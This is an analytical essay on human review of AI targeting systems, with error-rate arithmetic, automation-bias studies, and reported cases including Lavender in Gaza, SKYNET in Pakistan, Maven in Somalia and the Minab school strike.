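The classifier in the invented town flagged 485 military vehicles and 1,650 civilian ones. If reviewers catch a share c of the wrong flags and mistakenly reject a share r of the correct ones, they approve

1,650 × (1 − c) civilian vehicles and 485 × (1 − r) military ones.

None of the experiments above measured c for trained analysts checking a real military classifier, so the rates in the table are assumptions.

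| Wrong flags caught | Correct flags rejected | Civilian vehicles approved | Military vehicles approved | Civilian share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 165 | 485 | 25% |
| 90% | 20% | 165 | 388 | 30% |
| 50% | None | 825 | 485 | 63% |
| 50% | 20% | 825 | 388 | 68% |

When reviewers catch half of the errors, most of the vehicles they approve are civilian. Even the 90 per cent rate assumed earlier leaves far too many errors for their approval to serve as the final decision to attack, so later checks would still need to catch many errors.

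A catch rate also means little without the share of correct flags the reviewer rejected, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. Rejecting 20 per cent of the correct flags would leave 97 military vehicles unattacked, some of which might later be used to kill civilians or friendly troops.

Rejecting correct advice can also endanger civilians directly. If software correctly labels a vehicle an ambulance and a tired gunner dismisses the label, the gunner may fire on a crew that the advice could have saved. In a medical experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants made far fewer prescribing errors when software correctly warned them, but they also acted on incorrect warnings and missed errors that the software had failed to flag.

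A second reviewer could help if either person's objection were enough to stop a flag. Two people who each independently caught half of the wrong flags would let through about 412, compared with 825 for one person. They would also reject more correct flags. If both were fooled by the same vehicles, the second review would catch nothing new.

### When the same images fool person and machine

The same problem affects the combination of one reviewer and a classifier. It is tempting to multiply their error rates, but the chance that a wrong label gets through is

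the chance that the classifier is wrong × the chance that the reviewer accepts the label when it is wrong.

The second figure has to come from images the classifier got wrong, not from ordinary images. Reviewers might correctly identify 95 per cent of a random mix of vehicles. If they did as well on the 1,650 wrong flags, they would miss about 83. If they recognised only 60 per cent of the vehicles the classifier had misidentified, they would miss 660, eight times as many.

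Human reviewers and software are likely to make mistakes on the same images, because blur, dust and partial cover make images harder for both. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of ship navigation, used an automated adviser programmed to err more often on harder cases because the researchers considered this highly plausible for real systems. People also seem to benefit more from help on such cases. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a reliable aid raised accuracy on a difficult task but made no significant difference on an easy one. Reviewers therefore benefit most from a good label in difficult cases, but they are also least able to recognise a bad one in those cases.

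An average catch rate can hide this overlap. The 1,650 wrong flags include 300 ambulances and 1,350 civilian trucks. Reviewers who catch 90 per cent of each will approve 30 ambulances and 135 trucks. If they also mistake half of the ambulances for army vans, they will approve 150 ambulances, but could still catch 90 per cent overall by approving only 15 trucks. A force should therefore measure error rates by category for both its reviewers and its classifier.

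People may even learn the machine's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants who classified images with advice from a biased AI kept making the same kind of error as the AI after the researchers removed the advice. If analysts who have worked with a classifier for months label its next test set, their labels may repeat its errors and make it look more accurate than it is.

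### The hours a review takes

Checking 2,135 flags takes about 12 hours of work at 20 seconds each, or about 356 hours at 10 minutes each. A cell of 20 people could finish the quick review in 36 minutes, but the slow one would take them almost 18 hours without breaks. Attention fades long before that, so the slow review would need more people or several days, and by then many of the vehicles would have moved.

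These experiments don't establish how much the extra time raises the catch rate, so they don't settle whether it is worthwhile. In the aircraft game, participants switched slightly more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the shorter time may not be the cause. If reviewers caught half of the wrong flags with 20 seconds per flag and 90 per cent with 10 minutes, the additional 344 hours would prevent 660 wrong approvals, or one for about every 31 minutes of added review. Ten more minutes might achieve very little if reviewers have only the same blurred frame to look at. The time is more useful if they can check other footage, a second sensor or the vehicle's recent movements.

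### Changes that helped reviewers

Automation bias is hard to reduce. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that the remedies researchers had tried by then, including some that encouraged people to verify automated advice, had achieved little. Later results are somewhat more promising, although most come from outside the armed forces.

*Check the box!*, a paper on hiring software, describes earlier research in which users who encountered system errors during initial training later checked the system's output more carefully. Such training is probably more effective than a general warning. In the drone experiment, the robot's warnings about itself had little effect, and the Australian cadets who were warned seem to have ignored both good and bad labels. Training on real examples of the classifier's mistakes could teach reviewers which labels to doubt.

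Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which similar measures reduced overtrust. But participants in both the aircraft game and the drone simulation already had to answer first, and in the drone simulation most still switched to the robot's answer when it differed from theirs. A first answer does leave a record of the reviewer's own judgment, so a supervisor can recheck cases where it differed from the software's. Requiring one would be slow, though, because analysts would have to examine images without the boxes that now direct their attention.

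**Explanations.** Some forms of explanation help reviewers. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people used advice about uncrewed vehicles more accurately when the display gave more of the reasons for it. Showing the system's confidence didn't improve their accuracy or speed. Earlier studies found a benefit from graded warnings when participants had a second task, so confidence scores may help busy reviewers more. But scores that are too high for certain vehicles, such as the box-shaped vans in the earlier example, could mislead reviewers.

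In the Israeli study, giving participants more information made them as willing to accept recommendations from software as from human officers. This is an improvement only if the recommendations are right. Kahn and colleagues also warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

The best evidence for planted test cases comes from a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, in which 290 people competed for prizes by identifying cancerous cells on a medical labelling app. A third of the images were test cases with known answers, and participants received feedback on those. Cancerous cells made up 20 per cent of the other images. When 20 per cent of the test cases were also cancerous, individuals missed roughly 35 to 40 per cent of the cancerous cells among the other images. When half of the test cases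 were cancerous, individuals missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

The researchers also found a way to use the test cases without changing their mix. They asked people for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, averaged nine people's ratings for each image, and corrected the ratings using the known cases. The corrected ratings missed about 9 per cent of cancerous cells and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the others. Nine uncorrected yes-or-no votes per image missed 28 per cent of cancerous cells. The first correction, applied to each person separately, had made individual misses more common, so a force would need to test such a method before relying on it.

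A targeting cell could mix old images of known ambulances and trucks into the images its classifier flags as targets, as long as it kept the planted images out of the system that orders strikes. Reviewers would see errors often enough to stay alert, and their supervisors would learn what share of the errors reviewers catch in each category. A handful of ambulances would be too few to estimate that share reliably, as in tests of the classifier. Reviewers might also learn to recognise the planted images, or become so suspicious that they rejected more real targets.

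**Error rates by category.** None of these experiments gave reviewers the classifier's error rates for different kinds of vehicle. In the aircraft game, people learned only how thoroughly the adviser had been tested, which affected the cadets' trust in all its answers. Separate error rates might make reviewers more careful about the vehicles the classifier often misreads, or less careful about the rest. Researchers could test this by telling one group that the classifier is 95 per cent accurate and another that it misreads 60 ambulances in 100, then counting how many ambulances each group approves as targets and how many army vans each group rejects.

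## Systems that score people: Gaza and Pakistan

In most of those experiments, reviewers had a picture to compare with the software's answer. An officer who reviews a person's score may have little more than phone records, which don't show whether the person is a fighter. Leaks and interviews have made two such systems partly public: Lavender, which Israel has used in Gaza, and SKYNET, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) tried out on phone data from Pakistan. Lavender is the clearest reported case of an army using an average accuracy score to justify less human review.

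### The sample check in Gaza

Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war in Gaza. The Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call published the investigation, *‘Lavender’*, on 3 April 2024 without naming the officers.

By their account, the army had previously bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. For each commander, an officer had to cross-check the evidence of rank, find the home address and establish when the person was there. This was manageable for a few dozen people. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target. That added tens of thousands of people. A senior officer identified only as B. said Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members.

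Engineers trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then scored almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. People whose scores passed a threshold became potential targets, about 37,000 of them at the peak.

For the first two weeks of the war, officers used Lavender only as an aid. Intelligence staff then manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected, and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. After that, the army approved sweeping use of its list. Officers told Abraham that they had to treat Lavender's selections much like orders, and did not have to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the software had selected someone.

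They still checked that each person was male, for example by listening to the person's voice. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. spent about 20 seconds on each person and claimed to have "zero added value as a human". Besides this check, a strike needed only an estimate of civilian harm. In the first weeks, commanders reportedly accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Other software called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when people on the list entered their family homes. A strike on someone wrongly labelled a militant could therefore kill a whole family, and the army would have accepted those deaths for no military gain.

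### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In an April 2024 statement to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist" and called Lavender simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. According to a longer reply, IDF (2024), last updated on 19 October 2026, an analyst identifies the target after examining the intelligence, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF also says the software cannot be the sole basis for choosing a target, "regardless of how accurate" it is. If the army followed that rule, the result of a sample check could not have replaced the analyst's examination.

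| Reported claim | Evidence | Military's public reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Scores from 1 to 100 for almost everyone** | Anonymous officers | No AI system predicts who is a terrorist |
| **About 37,000 people marked** | Four anonymous officers | Lavender is not a list of people approved for attack |
| **Sample check with 90% accuracy** | Anonymous officers | Neither statement mentions it |
| **No need to examine the raw intelligence** | Anonymous officers | An analyst must examine every target |
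| **Reviews of about 20 seconds** | Mainly one officer, B. | Neither statement gives a review time |
| **15 or 20 civilian deaths allowed** | Two anonymous officers, one for each figure | Staff assess each strike separately |

Some of this conflict may arise because the military mostly describes its procedures, while the officers describe what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. But the two sides contradict each other on whether the software predicts who is a militant. Besides the interviews, Abraham has evidence from a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, in which the head of the data science centre at Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described software that ranks people by their likeness to known militants. The lecturer said that the unit sets the threshold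 and people make the final decision. This may have been a different or earlier system, but it shows that the army had worked on such predictions.

The Guardian also covered the story, but according to Fortune (2024), +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the newspaper, so its coverage does not add separate witnesses. The army has not published the sample, the list or any log of review times.

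### What a sample of several hundred can show

If the officers are right about the check, the 90 per cent figure was precision, because staff sampled only people whom Lavender had selected. The check therefore could not show how many militants Lavender had missed. In one respect, though, it was better than most tests that developers publish. It used real cases from the place where the army was fighting, so the result reflected the low share of militants in the population.

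At 90 per cent precision, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people who should not be on it. Abraham doesn't give the exact sample size, but a sample of 300 would have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, which puts the number of wrongly listed people between roughly 2,400 and 5,000. The army therefore didn't need a larger sample to know that the list contained thousands of mistakes.

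Measuring the error rate for particular groups would have required a much larger sample. If civil defence workers made up 2 per cent of the list, or 740 people, a sample of 300 would include about six of them. Even if staff confirmed all six as militants, the error rate among all 740 could be as high as 39 per cent. If all six were mistakes, overall accuracy would fall by only 2 percentage points.

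One officer said that "mistakes were treated statistically." If nobody could be sure about a person, the protocol was to go ahead because the results were good on average. But the duty to verify applies to each attack, and an average over the whole list hides how accuracy varies with the score. Someone just above the threshold is probably less likely to be a militant than someone who scores 100.

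B. defended the statistical approach and expressed more trust in it than in "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Grief and anger can distort judgment, and the old process has no published error rate to compare with Lavender's. But the number of people on each list also matters. If officers had been wrong about 20 per cent of a list of 50 commanders, they would have selected 10 people by mistake. Software with half that error rate would select 3,700 people by mistake from a list of 37,000.

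### Whom Lavender misidentified

The officers said that Lavender sometimes selected police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a militant's old phone. According to B., most of the mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. The check for a male voice would not catch these mistakes, though it could reveal that a militant's wife now had the phone.

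To find such errors, analysts could search the list for shared names, compare it with any police and civil defence staff lists they had, and recheck phones whose pattern of use had suddenly changed. They would need to repeat the phone check often, because people in Gaza lost phones or passed them on throughout the war. If 90 per cent of Lavender's identifications were right, 95 per cent of the phones were still with the person identified, and the two kinds of error were independent, the phone would lead to a militant only 85.5 per cent of the time. It is unclear whether the sample check counted phones that had changed hands as errors.

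Another officer argued that there is no time in war to investigate every target, so analysts should investigate only senior commanders. The old process might have been impossible at this scale. If it took one working day per person, 100 analysts would need 370 working days to check 37,000 people. But at ten minutes per person, instead of 20 seconds, the same analysts would need only about six ten-hour days. B. reported doing dozens of checks a day, and even 60 checks of 20 seconds take only 20 minutes. Longer checks would have helped only if analysts had other evidence to consult, such as recent calls.

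The survey of 2,015 Israeli military personnel described earlier found that they tended to distrust software, which seems to conflict with these accounts. But survey participants were free to reject a recommendation, while the officers Abraham interviewed mostly describe a policy set by their superiors and constant pressure to supply more targets. Training individual reviewers to resist automation bias would do little to change such a policy.

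### How the definition and threshold change the score

Hamas has a military wing, but it has also run Gaza's government, including the police. Abraham reports that the sample check measured affiliation with Hamas, yet elsewhere describes the remaining 10 per cent as people outside its military wing. These two standards can give very different accuracy rates. Suppose 270 of 300 people in a sample had some tie to Hamas, but 30 of the 270 were police or civil defence workers with no military role. The software would be right about 90 per cent of the sample by the first standard and 80 per cent by the second. At those rates, a list of 37,000 people would contain 3,700 mistakes by the first standard and 7,400 by the second.

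The stricter standard is closer to the army's own rules. The IDF says a person is a lawful target if they belong to an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or when they are directly participating in hostilities. Working in a Hamas-run ministry does not by itself meet either condition.

A source who had worked with Lavender's data science team said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. Their communications can resemble those of other civilians, so the software became more likely to select civilians when the army applied it to everyone in Gaza. If the people who checked the sample also counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives, their accuracy score would not have reflected this problem.

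The threshold also changed. B. said that when officers ran short of targets, they attacked people with lower scores, and that this added more police and civil defence workers to the list. Suppose 20,000 people passed the original threshold and 90 per cent of them were militants. If a lower threshold added 17,000 people, of whom 60 per cent were militants, precision for the whole list would fall to 76 per cent, and 8,800 people on it would be wrongly classified as militants. It is unclear which threshold applied to the sample and whether staff repeated the check after lowering the threshold.

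Commentators were still arguing over Lavender in late 2026. In *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, an opinion article for Israel National News, Neustein (2026) called Lavender an "inevitable appurtenance" of the conflict. The IDF likewise points to the tens of thousands of militants Hamas maintains and hides among civilians. Their numbers and concealment are a good reason to sort intelligence with software, but they don't justify accepting the software's results without examination.

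*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak on the German site netzpolitik.org, discusses an analysis that found that Lavender violated the law of armed conflict. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, published in +972, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. A score can create that appearance because it supplies a reason for each strike even if nobody has examined the person. How far it did so in Gaza depends on how people reviewed the targets, which is disputed.

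### SKYNET's seven couriers

The NSA had faced a similar problem a decade earlier. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces slides from June 2012 in which the agency's analysts describe a search for al-Qaeda couriers. They had the phone records of a few known couriers and searched about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan for others used in similar ways. Their software compared 80 features of each phone's use, including how its owner travelled.

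The analysts had only seven known courier phones. They trained a classifier on six and tested whether it could find the seventh, then repeated this, leaving out a different phone each time. For comparison they used 100,000 randomly chosen phones, whose owners they assumed were not couriers. They reported the false-alarm rate at a threshold that missed half of the couriers, then expanded the training data with phones from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier".

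| Training data | Published false-alarm rate | False alarms per 100,000 phones | False alarms among 55 million phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Known couriers** | 0.18% | 180 | 99,000 |
| **Known couriers and phones from reports** | 0.008% | 8 | 4,400 |

In *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, an article for the technology site Ars Technica, Grothoff and Porup (2016) also calculated 99,000. Their figure for the lower rate was 15,000, because they applied that rate to Pakistan's whole population instead of the 55 million phones.

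Even 4,400 false alarms would probably far outnumber the real couriers. If 100 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, the classifier would find 50 of them, and only about 1 per cent of the phones it flagged would be couriers' phones. For the classifier to match the 90 per cent precision reported for Lavender, Pakistan would have needed about 79,000 couriers.

Both published rates are also uncertain. With seven couriers, each one missed adds 14 percentage points to the miss rate. If the classifier found four of them, a 95 per cent interval for its recall would run from about 25 to 84 per cent. Eight false alarms in 100,000 are likewise compatible with about 1,900 to 8,700 false alarms among 55 million phones.

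Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Grothoff and Porup that the test would be worthless if the NSA had used the same records for training and testing. According to the slides, the analysts held out each courier in turn, which addresses part of this criticism, but it is unclear whether they also held out the random phones. Grothoff and Porup add that the seven couriers came from one known group, so training on six of them may have made the seventh unusually easy to find. Ball warned that the classifier would overlook terrorists who behaved differently from the known ones.

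The computer scientist George Danezis pointed out to Grothoff and Porup that there would be far fewer false alarms if the NSA searched only the contacts of people it already suspected. Among 10,000 such phones, 100 of them belonging to couriers, the classifier would correctly flag 50 and, at a false-alarm rate of 0.18 per cent, wrongly flag about 18. Precision would then be about 74 per cent, although couriers might be harder to distinguish from their friends and relatives than from random strangers.

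### A journalist as a correct answer

The NSA analysts also ran the classifier on all 55 million phones. Of the 500 with the highest scores, 21 were already under surveillance, whereas a random 500 would have included fewer than one. The analysts took this as a sign that they were "on the right track". The result suggests that the classifier found people who interested the agency, but people under surveillance are not necessarily couriers, and the slides do not show who owned the other 479 phones.

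The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Grothoff and Porup describe Zaidan as the highest-rated target overall, but the slide shows only that the phone scored highest in this group. The Intercept (2015) reported that Zaidan had spent years covering the Taliban and al-Qaeda and had interviewed Osama bin Laden. A reporter who travels to meet militants can easily have phone records like a courier's.

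The slide names Al Jazeera as Zaidan's employer but also labels Zaidan a member of al-Qaeda and gives a number from a terrorist watch list. The Intercept (2015) later reported that the basis for the label was unclear and quoted Zaidan calling the surveillance "immoral and unethical". If the watch list was wrong, checking the classifier's results against it would count a false alarm as a success. Lavender's sample check could have failed in the same way if staff relied on the records that had caused the software's errors. Independent evidence, such as a witness or a captured membership list, would be a better test, though it can also be wrong or out of date.

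It is not publicly known whether anyone used SKYNET's scores to choose people for drone strikes, what threshold the NSA applied in practice, or how thoroughly analysts checked the results. The Intercept's *SKYNET* documents include a second set of slides that lists the courier models alongside other signs, such as changing SIM cards often and switching a phone off. This suggests the scores were one of several leads. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* also considers it unlikely that the United States picked targets from SKYNET alone. It adds that belonging to a suspect network is not enough to make a person a lawful target, so even a correct match would not settle whether the person could lawfully be targeted.

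Zaidan later sued the US government, alleging that SKYNET had led officials to put him, a journalist, on a kill list. A federal judge dismissed the claim in 2018 because it relied on speculation to link the SKYNET list to a kill list.

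## What investigations of US strikes and shootdowns show

Zaidan's claim failed because it relied on speculation about how officials had used SKYNET's scores. Outsiders can learn more from investigations of strikes that went wrong, because investigators start from known deaths and trace the decisions that led to them. American forces made many of these mistakes with little or no AI, and those cases are a baseline for judging later ones.

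### Misidentification without AI

Misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan, according to a review of more than 2,000 incidents that Crootof (2026) cites in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*. This figure is a share of civilian harm incidents and doesn't show how often troops identified people correctly, so it can't be compared directly with a classifier's error rate.

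The share of incidents caused by misidentification suggests how many incidents better identification could prevent. Suppose a force causes 100 incidents a year, 50 of them through misidentification. A tool that halved the rate of misidentification would reduce the total to 75. If the tool also let the force carry out twice as many strikes, and the other risks per strike stayed the same, the total would rise to 150.

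Crootof adds that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. Better intelligence could have improved both, but the finding is evidence that careful identification doesn't have to reduce military success.

A drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops at the city's airport, and commanders expected another attack. Drone crews followed a white Toyota for about eight hours. They mistook its driver, the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi, for a militant and the water containers in the car for explosives. The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, found no violation of the law of war but did find confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for existing beliefs. He recommended that a separate team challenge the assumptions of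 the people preparing a strike.

The analysts had eight hours to review the car's movements, whereas a busy Maven cell might have 72 seconds per decision. The extra time didn't help, because the analysts interpreted each stop in light of their first suspicion. Crootof sees the same bias in the 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, which killed at least 42 people. More time therefore doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch a wrong label, whether it comes from software or an intelligence tip.

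### Automated labels in air defence

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Crootof considers automation bias a primary cause. In this account, the ship's Aegis combat system marked the airliner with the symbol for an Iranian fighter, and the crew trusted the symbol despite data that contradicted it.

The Navy's own investigation put more of the blame on the crew. It found that Aegis had worked as designed and had recorded the airliner climbing steadily, while some crew members reported that it was descending towards them. An operator had also picked up a signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, probably from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas airport, and attributed it to the airliner. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and fired on the airliner only about seven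 minutes after it took off.

According to the Navy, Aegis's altitude data were correct, so a test of Aegis alone would have given a good result. The mistake arose when the crew combined the data under stress and stopped questioning the "F-14" identification. Testers could find such a weakness only by testing the crew and the system together.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the software in American Patriot missile batteries mislabeled two friendly aircraft, and the batteries shot them down. On 23 March, a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy Hornet, killing its pilot.

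A British inquiry found that the Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes on radars. The criteria for that label were very broad because they had to cover many different missiles, and the Tornado's flight path fitted them. The equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

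The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later pointed out that with about 60 Patriot units in the region and 41,000 coalition flights, the radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Assuming one million observations, two wrongful shootdowns are an error rate of 0.0002 per cent. But the Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the war, so the two friendly aircraft were 18 per cent of these 11 targets. As in the invented town, rare errors can make up a large share of engagements when real targets are also rare.

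The board wanted operators to have more control. The risk is that a crew could hesitate over a real missile and the troops they are protecting could be killed. Waiting is easier to justify when the software can gather more evidence in the meantime, as it could with the Tornado.

### Maven in Somalia

In November 2026, the Intercept and Airwars, a research group that documents civilian harm, published a study of American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) relies on Manson's book for Maven's arrival in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase where US special forces were stationed. The study compares the two years before and after that date, using Airwars' records of alleged American strikes and its minimum counts of civilian deaths. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, and the last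 row is derived from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| **Alleged US strikes** | 64 | 153 |
| **Civilians killed, at minimum** | 25 | 79 |
| **Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians** | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| **Minimum deaths per strike** | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

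The change in the share of harmful strikes could be due to chance. One in 7 of the 64 strikes before Maven's arrival is about 9, and one in 5 of the 153 strikes after it is about 31. If those were the exact counts and the strikes were independent, a 95 per cent interval for the change would run from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17.

Even a clear difference would not show what Maven did, because other things changed at about the same time:

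- **Rules.** In March 2017 President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. According to The Intercept (2020), this removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The "before" period therefore covers about 15 months under the old rules and 9 under the new ones.
- **Approval.** The administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more extensively.
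- **Tempo.** American forces carried out five times as many strikes in November 2017 as in October, Airwars reported at the time, and attacked Islamic State in Somalia for the first time. Amnesty International's yearly counts, published in the Mail & Guardian, rose from 14 strikes in 2016 to 35 in 2017 and 47 in 2018.

The surge in strikes thus began before Maven arrived. Maven may still have helped sustain it, since one of its purposes was to find more targets. If so, the number of deaths per strike would miss part of its effect, because making more strikes possible can increase total deaths even if the risk of each strike stays the same. However, the "after" period includes time when operators in Somalia had stopped using Maven because its detections were so unreliable.

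A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, in the same months and under the same rules. Outsiders can't do this because the Pentagon keeps secret how many strikes used Maven. Officials could, though they would have to allow for units that used Maven mainly on difficult cases. The investigators would also have to assess civilian harm without knowing which strikes had used Maven.

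They would also need to agree on who was a civilian. Amnesty investigated a strike that killed three men whom a witness described as farmers. US Africa Command denied the allegation that the men had been asleep and said they belonged to al-Shabaab, the armed group it was fighting. Experts told the Intercept in 2020 that looser targeting standards could lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants. Official figures might then show no increase in harm even if there had been one.

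The military's own investigations don't supply this information either. The Pulitzer Center (2023) describes a Pentagon inquiry into a 2018 strike on a vehicle in Somalia that killed a woman and a child. The inquiry acknowledged both deaths but found that those involved had followed standard procedures. Such a finding can clear the crew without establishing why they thought the vehicle was a lawful target or whether software had influenced them.

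Palantir told Airwars and the Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Somali figures support neither this claim nor the claim that Maven caused the additional deaths. Later figures may be even harder to interpret. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that Africa Command announced at least 104 strikes there between January and late November 2026, but had stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025.

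### A vehicle near Barisha

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) links one strike from the same period to a specific Maven detection. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. While most surveillance aircraft were watching the compound, Maven reportedly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

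Shabibi identifies this vehicle as one carrying three men home from work at an olive press, about 300 metres from the raid. Helicopters fired on it, and two of the men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. The third, Barakat, lost an arm and told the broadcaster NPR that they had been on their way to drop him off. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. After NPR investigated, the military opened a second review but never released the results.

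If Barakat's account is right, an ordinary detection test would count Maven's result as a true positive, because the model detected a vehicle and a vehicle was there. The fatal mistake was inferring that the vehicle's occupants were a threat, and the published accounts don't suggest that the model made that inference. The same ability to detect what people had missed helped the troops in the Somalia raid, where Maven found a person hiding in bushes.

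Better recall gives people more judgments to make. If a model finds twice as many vehicles near a raid, commanders have twice as many to assess, possibly within seconds.

### How a school stayed on a target list

The most detailed account of the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab comes from a Bloomberg investigation of September 2026, which draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. The officials described overreliance on AI as one of several causes. Erfan (2026) summarises the investigation under a headline that overstates this finding, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*.

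The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, opposite a naval base. By 2017, walls and separate entrances appear to have cut it off from the base. Satellite pictures from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, but American databases continued to list the site as military.

In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them, as a reviewer should, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The correction did not reach the people who maintained the target list. The Decoder relays a similar account from the Los Angeles Times, which named the missed note and the separate systems as the two central failures.

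CNN's sources say that the military also bypassed warnings to re-verify. If so, missing information was only part of the problem, because the planners had a reason to check again. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target.

Most of the staff whose job was to look for such mistakes had gone. According to Crootof, the Pentagon had hired about 166 people under a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm. Erfan reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth's orders cut the staff by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20, and that the team at Central Command, which covers Iran, shrank from ten people to one. No civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site before the attack.

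A full team might also have missed the school, but it would have had a realistic chance of noticing it. Checking 1,000 targets at half an hour per site takes 500 hours, which is 50 hours each for ten people or more than 12 working weeks for one person. The list had existed for a long time, so a team could have done most of this work before the war.

In preparing the opening attack, military staff used Maven to build and vet lists of proposed targets in minutes, work that had once taken hours. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it didn't.

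Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that the missiles struck on the morning of 28 February, while between 170 and 264 pupils were present. It counts three missiles on the compound, while Erfan's summary mentions two. Bellingcat, an open-source investigation group, identified a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States was firing in this war.

### Counts of the dead

Most published death tolls fall between 156 and 175. Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, and a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) also reports 157 dead, and at least 95 wounded.

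Many earlier counts were higher. In March, the chair of the same UN mission put the toll above 168 (UN News, 2026), and the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) gave at least 175. Counts often fall when investigators match names and remove duplicates, which may explain the difference. Airwars recorded the names and ages of the dead, as it explains in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, so others can check its list.

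### An inquiry without a published result

Some Pentagon officials reportedly knew within hours that an American missile had hit the school, while President Trump suggested that Iran was responsible. On 11 March the New York Times reported that, according to a preliminary military finding, the United States was responsible and the targeting data was outdated. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

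In June, senators sought to withhold Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted the full report (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). Lawmakers asked for it again in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). That month, The Jerusalem Post relayed a CNN report that a related intelligence review had also been delayed (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*).

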